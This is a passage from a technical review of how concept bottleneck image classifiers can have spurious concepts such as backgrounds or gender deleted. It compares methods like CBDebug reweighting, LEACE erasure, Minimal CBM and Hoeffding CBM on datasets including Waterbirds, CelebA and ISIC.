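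The adversary requires a gender label for the person in every training photograph. Where such labels exist, Tong and colleagues recommend using them instead of removing concepts. But a user who wants to delete "lake" usually has no background labels.

### Using the deleted concept as a label

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, gets background labels from the deleted concepts. A high score for "lake" is good evidence that the photograph shows a lake, even though it is a bad reason to call the bird a waterbird. Plain retraining ignores this evidence. It uses the same photographs, in which 95% of waterbirds are on water, so every proxy for water still predicts the label.

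CBDebug first records the scores of all the deleted concepts for every training photograph. It then uses permutation weighting to decide how much each photograph should count. This needs two versions of the data. In one, each photograph's scores stay with its own class label. In the other, the labels are in random order, so the scores and labels are unrelated. A classifier learns to estimate η, the probability that a given combination of scores and label came from the shuffled version, and the photograph's weight is

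u = η / (1 − η)

In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. Shuffling the labels would pair the waterbird label with a land background in about 825 photographs. If the scores identified the background perfectly, η would be 825 / (825 + 56) = 0.94, and each of the 56 photographs would get a weight of 14.7. The next table compares ideal weights like this one with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user's deletions.

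| Group | Photographs | Expected after shuffling | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights favour the right groups but not strongly enough, as one would expect if the scores measure the background imperfectly. Weighting raises the share of waterbirds on land from 5% to about 39% and lowers the share of landbirds on land from 95% to 88%. Ideal weights would make both shares 74%.

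Reweighting also affects proxies that nobody has deleted. Suppose a "reeds" neuron responds to 80% of water backgrounds and 10% of land backgrounds, regardless of the bird.

| Weights | Waterbird photographs with "reeds" | Landbird photographs with "reeds" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 13% |
| CBDebug's averages | 53% | 19% |
| Ideal | 28% | 28% |

"Reeds" strongly predicts the type of bird without weights, but ideal weights remove that correlation, so using the concept no longer helps the final layer predict the label. The same is true of every other concept that predicts the label only through the background, including weak proxies and neurons with misleading names. Deleting these concepts one by one would require finding them first.

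The method can also harm the model. If the "lake" neuron partly responds to webbed feet, reweighting also weakens the link between webbed feet and waterbirds. Deleting a good bird concept by mistake weakens a useful link even more. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that inaccurate feedback can undermine the gains.

When a few photographs have very large weights, training can become unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the images. It is most likely to alter photographs with low weights, which tend to show the familiar pairing of bird and background:

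probability of alteration = ((u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min))^γ

Here u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights, and γ is usually 2. For Post-hoc CBM, the altered image blends 75% of the original photograph with 25% of a generated picture of one of the deleted concepts, and the label stays the same. For example, a photograph of a duck on a lake might be blended with a picture of bamboo. But CBDebug chooses the concept at random, so it might also blend in a picture of another lake, which would not weaken the shortcut.

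The last step is to refit the final layer on the weighted and altered images. The backbone and the concept neurons are unchanged.

### Results on Waterbirds

Six computer science graduate students read the concepts that a Post-hoc CBM used and marked the ones they considered spurious. GPT-3.5 then did the same. The table gives accuracies in per cent. For worst-group accuracy, it also gives the standard deviation over sessions or training runs.

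| Model | Average, users | Worst group, users | Average, GPT-3.5 | Worst group, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 63.5 | 25.8 ± 3.0 |
| Concepts deleted, no retraining | 61.2 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 64.6 | 2.5 ± 1.1 |
| Plain retraining | 66.9 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 69.0 | 38.0 ± 5.5 |
| Retraining with altered images only | 64.5 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.9 ± 6.7 |
| Retraining with weights only | 80.0 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 80.1 | 61.9 ± 15.8 |
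| CBDebug (weights and altered images) | 73.6 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 76.0 | 58.3 ± 6.0 |

Deletion alone greatly reduced accuracy on the worst-performing group. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the model, which used only 10 to 30 concepts, had relied too heavily on the background to classify well without it. GPT-3.5 deleted more concepts than the users did, which is consistent with the larger drop in accuracy after its deletions.

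Plain retraining more than repaired this damage. The result differs from that of Tong and colleagues, perhaps because this model had a much shorter list of concepts to draw on and a strict limit on how many it could use, so deleting the main scenery words made the background somewhat harder to recover. GPT-3.5's more thorough deletions also led to a better result after retraining, so an edit that looks disastrous before retraining can still work well afterwards.

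Most of CBDebug's improvement came from the weights. Adding altered images lowered the average result whether GPT-3.5 or the users made the choices, though by less than the spread between runs. The altered images made the worst-group results more consistent only when GPT-3.5 made the choices.

The 26-point gain with real users is large, but this model started from an unusually low level. Its final worst-group accuracy of 51.9% is hardly better than guessing between two classes, and it is below the 60.0% that the ordinary network of Sagawa and colleagues reached without any correction.

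Enouen and Galhotra also tested PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches instead of words. Deletion raised its worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4%. Plain retraining then lowered it to 72.5%, while CBDebug raised it to 79.4%. Retraining changed the backbone as well as the final layer, so the network could learn new patches that showed the background.

### Which concepts take over

Plain retraining shifted the Post-hoc CBM's weight to other concepts. Before deletion, its five most important concepts for "landbird" included "forest" and "tree". After retraining, these were gone, and "bamboo" and "green primary color" had joined the top five. For "waterbird", the model had replaced "harbor" and "lake" with other concepts, including "water".

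"Bamboo" describes many of the training images even better than "forest" did, because bamboo forest is one of the two land backgrounds in Waterbirds. A user could spot and delete both "bamboo" and "water" in a second round. "Green primary color" is harder to judge. A user would probably keep it because it comes from a list of bird attributes, but its CLIP score may reflect green leaves as much as green feathers.

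After CBDebug, all the top concepts had names that describe birds. For "waterbird" they were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". Those for "landbird" included "iridescent bill" and "hawk-like body". They also included "olive upper tail", which had been in the top five from the start and could respond to foliage as well as birds. The higher worst-group accuracy is stronger evidence of improvement than the names are.

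The same thing happened in the MetaShift test with cats and dogs, where indoor scenes were the shortcut for cats. "Bookcase" was one of the top five concepts for "cat". After it was deleted, plain retraining replaced it with "bedroom", while CBDebug replaced it with "bird". A bird isn't part of a cat either, but it is weaker evidence of whether the photograph was taken indoors.

### Pets, faces and skin lesions

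Enouen and Galhotra ran three further tests in which GPT-3.5 chose the concepts. The table shows accuracy in per cent for MetaShift and CelebA. For ISIC, a collection of photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, it shows the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50.

| Model | MetaShift, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5 | 76.2 | 8.7 | 39.3 |
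| Concepts deleted, no retraining | 79.6 | 19.9 | 6.5 | 41.7 |
| Plain retraining | 83.0 | 79.9 | 22.2 | 37.7 |
| Retraining with weights only | 84.1 | 73.9 | 53.3 | 52.6 |
| CBDebug | 87.5 | 68.7 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

On MetaShift, there was little to repair, and plain retraining did not help. With real users, worst-group accuracy fell from 84.5% to 73.9% after deletion. Plain retraining brought it back to 84.4%, and CBDebug raised it to 89.3%.

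On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair and gender is the shortcut, deletion reduced average accuracy to 19.9%. A model that labeled nearly everyone blond would have about this accuracy, since only around 15% of the people in CelebA are blond. The original model had used "male face" as evidence of dark hair, and without it the score for dark hair was probably too low to beat the score for blond hair in almost every photograph.

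CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy by 7.5 points. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because gender helps predict hair colour in a test set with the same imbalance as the training set. The new explanations are not very convincing. The top concepts for dark hair included "Dark color", which is sensible, but also "granite", "mirror" and "house". Both "Less visible roots" and "More visible roots" counted towards blond hair, as they had from the start.

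The ISIC test covers seven artefacts, including rulers, ink marks and hair, that may accompany one diagnosis more often than the other. The original model did worse than guessing on test images chosen to expose such shortcuts. CBDebug raised the score to 58.0 (standard deviation 11.6), which is still far too low for medical use. Using altered images without weights gave a score of 18.6. Because blending generated pictures into medical photographs was a known risk, Enouen and Galhotra set γ to 5 in this test so that CBDebug would alter fewer photographs.

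### Who decides what is spurious?

The six students often disagreed. Two of them reviewed each trained model, and their average agreement on the text concepts was 51.4% for Waterbirds and 44.8% for MetaShift. Enouen and Galhotra don't define the measure. If it is the share of concepts on which both users made the same choice, two people choosing by coin toss would agree about as often. If it compares only the concepts that users deleted, the figures are less worrying. On PIP-Net's image patches, agreement was 97.9% and 82.4%, so the users could agree when they saw what a concept responded to.

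Reweighting may make this disagreement between users less harmful. If one user deletes "lake" and another deletes "harbor", both sets of scores still help identify photographs with water. Disagreement does more harm with plain deletion, because whichever word a user overlooks stays in the model. Even so, CBDebug's worst-group accuracy varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Differences between users can't be the only cause, since the accuracy from retraining with weights alone varied as much when GPT-3.5 chose the concepts.

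*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) warns that human review is expensive and subjective, and that reviewers may mark attributes that are present only by chance.

Automated judges are cheaper, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as the students. With GPT-3.5's choices, CBDebug's worst-group accuracy was higher than with the students' choices on Waterbirds (58.3% against 51.9%) and lower on MetaShift (87.5% against 89.3%). But both judges had an easy task. Enouen and Galhotra had seeded the list with words for textures, places and objects, and they told the students that it contained potentially spurious candidates. Most of the good concepts for Waterbirds came from human-made bird attributes. Only MetaShift and CelebA had concepts from a language model, GPT-4o, and the researchers pruned those by hand. A list taken straight from a language model may have fewer obvious words for the background, which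 could leave CBDebug without the scores it needs to compute weights.

A language model given only concept names is also likely to miss proxies such as "clay", which the gender predictor of Tong and colleagues selected. Deleting the concepts selected by the predictor reduced bias slightly more than deleting those selected by the language model, but the difference is too small to mean much.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence in a method for image classifiers in general. A language model first discards candidates that are properties of the object and keeps those that describe its context. The method then edits images to add or remove each remaining candidate and measures how much the classifier's output changes. A plausible candidate that doesn't affect the output therefore doesn't lead to retraining.

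Some concepts are hard to judge even with perfect information. In ImSitu, "a nurse", "a receptionist desk" and "a blow dryer" were among the concepts that best predicted that a person was a woman, while "a football" and "a surgeon" predicted a man. A blow dryer is good evidence that someone is drying hair, but for most other activities it may be better evidence of the person's gender than of what the person is doing. Tong and colleagues note that removing such concepts may make a model fairer but less accurate for certain classes.

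CBDebug can't make this distinction, because its deletions apply to every class. With 200 activities, a user would have to keep or delete "a blow dryer" for all of them.

### When the list of deletions is incomplete

A user may also find one shortcut and miss another. Alavi analyses this case in a simplified linear model where the shortcuts are independent given the class. Training on edited images removes the influence of some shortcuts, and the model classifies a photograph correctly if the remaining evidence for its class outweighs the evidence against it.

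Suppose the bird itself adds 2.0 to the correct class's score, while the background can shift it by 1.5 and a website's watermark, found mainly on waterbird photographs, can shift it by 2.5. These two shortcuts raise the score when they match the class and lower it when they don't.

| Waterbird photograph | No correction | Background corrected | Watermark corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| On water, no watermark | 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1.0, right | 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, wrong | 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5, right |
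| On land, no watermark | 2.0 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2.0, wrong | 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, wrong | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, right |

Correcting the background causes an error on the first photograph, because the water had been making up for the missing watermark. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi proves that, in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as training corrects more shortcuts, although individual groups can get worse. It isn't always necessary to correct every shortcut. Here, correcting the watermark alone is enough, because the bird's 2.0 then exceeds the background's 1.5.

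CBDebug only approximates such a correction, and real shortcuts are often related, so these results are at most a guide. They suggest that a user should check the model's performance on every group after a deletion, and shouldn't undo the deletion just because performance on one group has dropped.

### A case where retraining did not bring the shortcut back

Deletion followed by retraining has worked much better in some text classifiers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a classifier trained to identify professions from biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person looked at features inside the language model that processed the biographies and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted words associated with women. Switching off these features removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on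 gender, even before retraining. The features the person chose worked as well as features chosen using gender labels.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates this procedure by using a language model to judge which features are unrelated to the profession. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) adds retraining. Its best classifiers then identified the profession about 93% of the time and gender only about 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

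One likely reason for the difference is where the deletion takes place. Switching off a feature inside the language model changes everything later layers compute from it, including the representation the classifier uses. Deleting "lake" from a CBM leaves the image embedding unchanged, and the remaining concept scores are all still computed from it.

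## Which designs keep the deleted information out?

One way to make a deletion last is to edit the image embedding before the model scores any concept. If the embedding contained nothing about lakes, no concept score computed from it could stand in for "lake". Other designs leave the embedding unchanged and instead change what the neurons learn, which values they can output, or how the final layer combines those values. Most of the researchers who proposed these designs measured leakage in general and didn't delete a spurious concept, so their results only partly show which designs keep deleted information out.

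### Erasing a concept from the embedding

The simplest edit removes one direction from the image embeddings. If t is CLIP's text vector for "lake", scaled to length 1, the edit replaces each embedding e with e − (e · t) t. The "lake" score is then zero for every image. But other directions will still correlate with lakes, so proxy concepts would remain.

LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", removes those correlations as well. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest linear edit that leaves every coordinate of an embedding uncorrelated with a chosen concept. If the concept has a single value z, such as a lake label or the "lake" score, the edited embedding is

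r(x) = x − σ ẑ(x) / v

Here σ lists the covariance of each coordinate with z, ẑ(x) is the best linear estimate of z from the embedding (measured from its average), and v is the variance of that estimate.

If no coordinate correlates with z, no weighted sum of coordinates does either. On the images used to compute the edit, a linear classifier can then predict a yes-or-no concept no better than by giving every image the same probability. The guarantee covers concept scores that are weighted sums of the embedding, a linear final layer on top of them, and even the residual predictor in Post-hoc CBM. It also covers weak proxies, because averaging a hundred scores that don't correlate with lakes produces another score that doesn't. (The model must not rescale the edited embedding to a fixed length afterwards, since that step isn't linear.)

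When z is the "lake" score itself, the edit has a simple effect on every other concept:

new score = old score − slope × (lake score − its average)

The slope comes from regressing the old score on the lake score. In the earlier example, the leaky neuron's "webbed feet" score was 0.8 × actual feet + 0.6 × water, with feet and water independent. The slope is 0.6, so the edit leaves 0.8 × actual feet, as the user wanted.

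The result is worse when birds and backgrounds are correlated. Suppose the "webbed feet" and "lake" neurons are both perfectly accurate and output 1 for yes and −1 for no. Half the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of the birds are on their usual background, so the correlation between the two scores is 0.9. The edit subtracts 0.9 times the "lake" score from the "webbed feet" score, even though the "webbed feet" score had no leakage.

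| Photograph | "Webbed feet" before | "Webbed feet" after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 1.9 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −0.1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | −1.9 |

The signs are still right, but a measurement error of 0.2 could now cause mistakes on the two most common kinds of photograph. Moving a waterbird from land to water also lowers its score by 1.8, so water has become evidence against waterbirds. The guarantee concerns correlations across a set of images, which can be zero even when the background changes every bird's score.

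A user could avoid this damage by computing the edit on photographs in which bird type and background are unrelated, or on training photographs reweighted to remove the correlation. The slope for an accurate "webbed feet" neuron would then be zero, while the edit would still remove the 0.6 × water term from the leaky neuron. But this requires some photographs of waterbirds on land, which are rare in the Waterbirds training set.

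LEACE doesn't protect against nonlinear classifiers, such as decision trees, which can detect a concept through patterns other than linear correlation. Belrose and colleagues used it on language models to measure their reliance on part-of-speech information and to reduce gender bias. Those tests don't show how erasing a concept would affect worst-group accuracy in an image classifier with a concept bottleneck.

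### Labels from detected regions

VLG-CBM, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, changes the labels that neurons learn from. An image is labeled as showing "webbed feet" only if Grounding-DINO finds them and draws a box around them. During training, the method also crops some images to a single box and labels the crop with only that box's concept.

Using a detector closes one route for leakage, because a good detector finds no feet in a picture of an empty pond, even if CLIP gives the picture a high score for feet. The crops also help, because a picture cropped closely around a foot contains little background.

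However, a neuron trained on accurate labels can still use the water that usually surrounds webbed feet to predict them. This may be why VLG-CBM, despite its more accurate concept scores on birds, lost about as much accuracy on Waterbirds as an ordinary network did.

Pasting webbed feet into forest scenes would directly weaken the link between the feet and their usual surroundings. Li and Huai do paste patches into other training images, but they chose the patches by how rare the concepts were, not to separate objects from their surroundings. Neither group tested deletion. Region labels should at least make the "lake" neuron more accurate, so deleting it removes what its name describes. The main drawback is having to run a detector on every training image for every candidate concept.

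### Penalising extra information

Ordinary CBM training rewards a neuron for tracking its concept but doesn't penalize it for tracking other things too. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) base their argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* on this gap. Training requires only that each concept be predictable from its own part of the bottleneck, so a part that encoded the entire image would still meet the requirement.

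Their Minimal CBM adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, it sets a target of 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Leaving out constants, the model minimises

class loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ (score − target)²

Suppose the "webbed feet" score is 3.4 for a photograph of a duck on a lake and 2.6 for one of the same duck on a lawn. Both scores correctly indicate webbed feet, so the concept loss barely distinguishes them, but the new term adds a penalty of 0.16 for each. A score of 3 for both photographs would avoid the penalty and give no information about whether the duck was on the lake. The model also adds random noise to its scores, which hides small differences.

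The penalty reduces I(z_j; x | c_j), the information that score z_j contains about image x beyond the true concept c_j. It applies even when this extra information helps predict the class, which is essential for removing a shortcut.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors off the concept list. They then measured how much the bottleneck reduced uncertainty about those factors, beyond the reduction from the listed concepts alone. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM at the strongest penalty. MPI3D contains images of objects held by a robot arm, and AwA2 contains images of animals.

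| Images | Leakage, ordinary CBM | Leakage, Minimal CBM | Accuracy, ordinary CBM | Accuracy, Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3d | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3d, the listed concepts reveal little about the class, so a model that uses only those concepts should do badly. The large drop in accuracy is a sign that the penalty worked. With a weaker penalty on Shapes3d, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but accuracy was still 100%. Class information must have been leaking in a form the measure missed, so low leakage for a few chosen factors doesn't prove that a bottleneck carries only the listed concepts.

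The CIFAR-10 test is the closest to deleting concepts from a language-generated CBM. It used the GPT-3 concept list of Oikarinen and colleagues, training the model on 64 concepts and treating the rest as missing. This resembles deleting more than half the list and retraining everything. Leakage about the missing concepts fell by less than one percentage point, and even a network without concept training scored only 19.8%.

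Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for highly varied images. Errors in the concept scores may be part of the reason. The models identified the listed CIFAR-10 concepts correctly only about 85% of the time. A neuron's mistakes depend on what else is in the picture, so they carry information about it.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a different penalty. With X for the image, Z for the network's internal features, C for the concepts and Y for the class, they maximise

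I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

The last term reduces how much the concepts reveal about the image, while the middle term rewards information about the class. This combination is poorly suited to keeping out spurious concepts. Water predicts the type of bird in the training photographs, so the middle term rewards information about water just as it does information about feet.

The penalty reduced leakage when the model had its full list of concepts. It raised the accuracy of a jointly trained CBM on CUB from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered a score for impurities in individual concepts from 4.69 to 2.01. Galliamov and colleagues then removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the class. The impurity score was 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it. The penalty still helped, but the remaining concepts were almost three times as impure as those of the unpenalised model with its full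 list.

Compression may not have caused the improvement. When Galliamov and colleagues tracked information during training, some ordinary CBMs retained less information about the image than their penalised versions. They suggest that the ordinary models had discarded useful features. Their comparison of six values of β was also inconclusive, so it gives users little guidance on how strong to make the penalty.

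### Rounding scores to yes or no

If "webbed feet" scores 0.8 on a lake and 0.6 on a lawn, a hard CBM rounds both to 1, which removes the difference due to water. But if the feet are hard to see and the scores are 0.52 and 0.48, rounding turns a difference of 0.04 into a difference of 1.

Rounding therefore works best when the neurons make few mistakes. In tests by Almudévar and colleagues on MPI3D, the neurons identified every listed concept correctly, so the rounded scores matched the true concepts and couldn't pass on any other information. Two designs that round their concepts reached only 24.2% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary CBM. On CIFAR-10, where the neurons often made mistakes, the same designs reached 68.9% and 62.3%, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary CBM.

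Binary scores can also reveal a deleted concept if there are enough of them. Suppose 101 concepts each correctly indicate whether a lake is present 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote would then be right about 98% of the time. Related concepts share many errors, so a real vote would do worse, but a final layer can still add up weak evidence from rounded scores. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues in which adding meaningless binary concepts made a hard CBM more accurate.

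Hard concepts usually reduce classification accuracy, and each needs a cut-off, which CLIP's similarities don't provide. In Park's shuffled-label test, a hard CBM's accuracy fell to chance, which shows that rounding can block meaningless information. The test didn't cover deleting a meaningful concept while its proxies stayed on the list.

### A final layer with no weights to refit

Sun and colleagues propose replacing the trained final layer with a fixed table. They ask GPT-4 for the visible parts of each class, then for the typical shape, colour or size of each part. The table has a 1 where GPT-4 linked a concept to a class and a 0 elsewhere. Each class's score is the sum of its linked concepts' scores.

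Deleting a concept clears one row of the table. The model has no final-layer weights to refit, so deleting "lake" can't shift its weight to "reeds". Asking the language model for an object's parts should also keep most scenery off the concept list.

The shortcut can still return through the concept neurons, because Sun and colleagues train them partly on class labels. If "webbed feet" counts towards "waterbird", the "webbed feet" neuron can reduce the classification loss by responding to water. Retraining after the deletion would strengthen this leakage in a concept the user wants to keep. Deleting without retraining avoids this, but any response to water that the neuron has already learned remains.

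### Curves instead of weights

Bénard and colleagues replace the linear final layer because, they argue, its linearity can encourage leakage. A concept often has little effect until its score reaches some threshold, and then has a strong one. A linear layer may select a second, irrelevant concept just to approximate this threshold effect.

They demonstrate this with two invented concepts. The score g₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class score y depends on it alone:

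y = 10 (g₁ − 0.5) if g₁ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The second score has no effect of its own, but it contains leaked information about the first:

g₂ = 1 − 2g₁ if g₁ is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Both y and g₂ also include a little noise. A linear fit on g₁ accounts for 0.80 of the variance in y. Adding g₂ raises this to 0.94, because without noise

y = 10g₁ + 5g₂ − 5

For example, if g₁ is 0.2, then g₂ is 0.6, and the formula gives 2 + 3 − 5 = 0, the correct value. The irrelevant concept cancels the part of the line that would otherwise fall below zero.

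A Hoeffding CBM first fits an ensemble of small decision trees to the concept scores. It then rewrites the result as a sum of functions, in practice one curve per concept:

class score = constant + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + …

Many different sums could give the same predictions. The Hoeffding decomposition makes the sum unique by requiring that functions of several concepts contain nothing that functions of fewer concepts could express. The method keeps the curves that vary most across the training images, up to a chosen number of concepts per class. It then refits the model so that most curves only rise or only fall. In the toy case, the method explained 0.99 of the variance, and the curve for g₂ was almost flat.

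Bénard and colleagues prove that, in theory, the decomposition gives no role to a concept that adds nothing once the relevant concepts are known. To test this, they ran another version of the planted-concept experiment with one leaky copy of every concept. They made each copy by taking the original concept's CLIP scores, capping the highest fifth at a single value, and adding noise. The table shows the share of selected concepts that were copies, with five concepts per class.

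| Images | Linear CBM | Hoeffding CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 0.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 50% | 0.0% |
| RESISC-45 | 42% | 3.5% |
| CUB | 72% | 24% |
| ImageNet | 72% | 3.8% |

The copies made up half of each list, so a random choice would also have picked them about half the time. The linear models did no better than chance overall, even though each copy was a degraded version of a concept that was still available.

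The Hoeffding layer should give no weight to a leaky "reeds" score as long as the original concept, "lake", is still on the list. Pruning "lake" without refitting would therefore leave no weight on "reeds". But if the layer is refitted after "lake" is deleted, "reeds" may be the best remaining source of the same information, and it would then count as relevant under the theorem.

Curves can make this worse, as the toy case shows. If a user deletes g₁ and the noise is negligible, a straight line in g₂ accounts for 36% of the variance in y. A flexible curve accounts for 60%, because it can fit the sharp difference between a g₂ of zero and any positive value. This flexibility protects the model before a deletion, but it also lets the model extract more from a proxy afterwards.

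This is the only bottleneck design here whose developers tested it by deleting spurious concepts. Pruning did less damage than in a linear model but seldom helped without refitting.

The proof also assumes that no concept score can be computed from the others. By the rank argument, this assumption fails for lists of more than 768 concepts with the version of CLIP in these tests. Even so, the planted copies were rare on RESISC-45 and ImageNet, the two collections with longer lists. The method also doesn't correct inaccurate neurons. A Hoeffding CBM for satellite images counted "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" as evidence of forest, which Bénard and colleagues attribute to the blue-green colour of forests seen from above.

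The Hoeffding CBM is often more accurate than the linear model. With five concepts per class, it reached 60.5% on ImageNet, compared with 41.2% for the linear model. On CUB, which has only about 30 training images per species, it was less accurate, with 40.4% against 44.1%.

### Arranging concepts by cause

In all the designs so far, any concept can contribute directly to any class unless the fit or a fixed table rules it out. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) arrange the concepts and the class in a causal graph and compute each variable only from its direct causes. An algorithm proposes links from correlations in the data. A language model with access to relevant documents then decides the direction of uncertain links and discards those it judges spurious.

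Discarding a link is a kind of automatic deletion, and one experiment tested it on the task of classifying handwritten digits as odd or even. All the odd digits were green in training, but in the test the even ones were green instead. The algorithm found a link between colour and parity, and the language model removed it.

All the models still failed on the test images, including the one without the link, because the network that turns images into concepts had learned to use colour. When De Felice and colleagues supplied the correct digit, the causal model's accuracy rose to about 90%, improving more than any other model's. Removing the link therefore kept colour out of the step from digit to parity, but colour still affected the estimate of the digit. In the bird example, this would be as if "lake" no longer directly influenced the prediction, but the estimate of "webbed feet" still depended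 on water.

A causal graph can block influence between concepts more reliably than an ordinary linear CBM. In an invented hiring task with CelebA faces, the causal model let "attractive" affect "should be hired" only through "qualified", so fixing the value of "qualified" reduced the effect of "attractive" to 0.0%. The linear CBM also had a direct link from "attractive" to "should be hired", and fixing "qualified" raised the effect from 12.3% to 21.9%.

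But the model has another route that the graph doesn't show. A variable is a weighted sum of its causes, and a separate network chooses the weights afresh for each image:

V_i = Σ_j θ_ij(x) V_j

If the network sets the weight on "webbed feet" to 1.0 when the background is water and 0.2 when it is trees, the background affects the predicted class even though the graph contains no "lake".

An experiment by De Felice and colleagues on Asia, a simulated dataset about lung disease, suggests how much information this route can carry. When they removed several concepts, a linear CBM's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while the causal model's fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%. They reasonably present this as an advantage when useful concepts are missing, but it also suggests that when a user deletes a concept on purpose, the model may still use that concept's information.

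The method also depends on a correct graph. On a protein dataset with 17 true links, the language model cut the number of wrong links from 17 to 7. If a wrong link connects a background to a class, the shortcut looks like a cause in the graph.

### The case for keeping leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. For example, if the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", the model may be unable to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way.

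In an experiment on CUB with only 22 concepts, a CBM designed to prevent leakage reached 47.61% accuracy, while a hybrid model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.31%. The hybrid model's concept predictions were almost equally accurate, and it used the named concepts in much the same way. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, compared with 4.45 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting points.

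The hybrid model needed a special training term to keep the deleted information out. The term requires the model to classify correctly when the true values replace its concept scores, which encourages it to take each concept's information from the named score. Without the term, the overlap fell to 2.01 out of five.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the leaked information must supply what the concept list lacks for predicting the class. The second, localisation, is that any information only one concept contributes must be in that concept's part of the bottleneck, where a user can change it.

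The argument is persuasive for language-generated CBMs, whose concept lists often miss features that are hard to describe, but it is harder to apply when the goal is to delete a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help models learn shortcuts, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and leaves it out of the defence. The 26-point gain on CUB doesn't show whether the unnamed units captured fine details of plumage, each species' usual habitat, or both, because either would raise scores on ordinary test photographs.

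Sufficiency even works against the user once a concept is deleted. With "lake" gone, the remaining concepts lack background information that helps predict the training labels. A model trained to have sufficient leakage would therefore put information about lakes into its unnamed units.

Localisation is more useful if "lake" stays on the list during training. The information that only "lake" provides should then be in the "lake" score, and the user can replace that score with its average after training, without retraining. Ghili and colleagues proposed the same order of steps for sensitive attributes. However, the training term encourages localisation but doesn't guarantee it, and it needs concept labels that a language-generated CBM can get only from models such as CLIP. The condition also doesn't cover information that "lake" shares with "reeds", so the user would have to remove "reeds"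 too.

To remove information about lakes but keep details of plumage, a user could in principle apply LEACE, a linear erasure method, to the features before they reach the concept neurons and the unnamed units. This would remove linear information about lakes from both while leaving most other details available. The experiments described here don't test this combination. It would also have the weakness shown in the table of webbed-feet scores, unless the erasure used photographs that separate the birds from their usual backgrounds.
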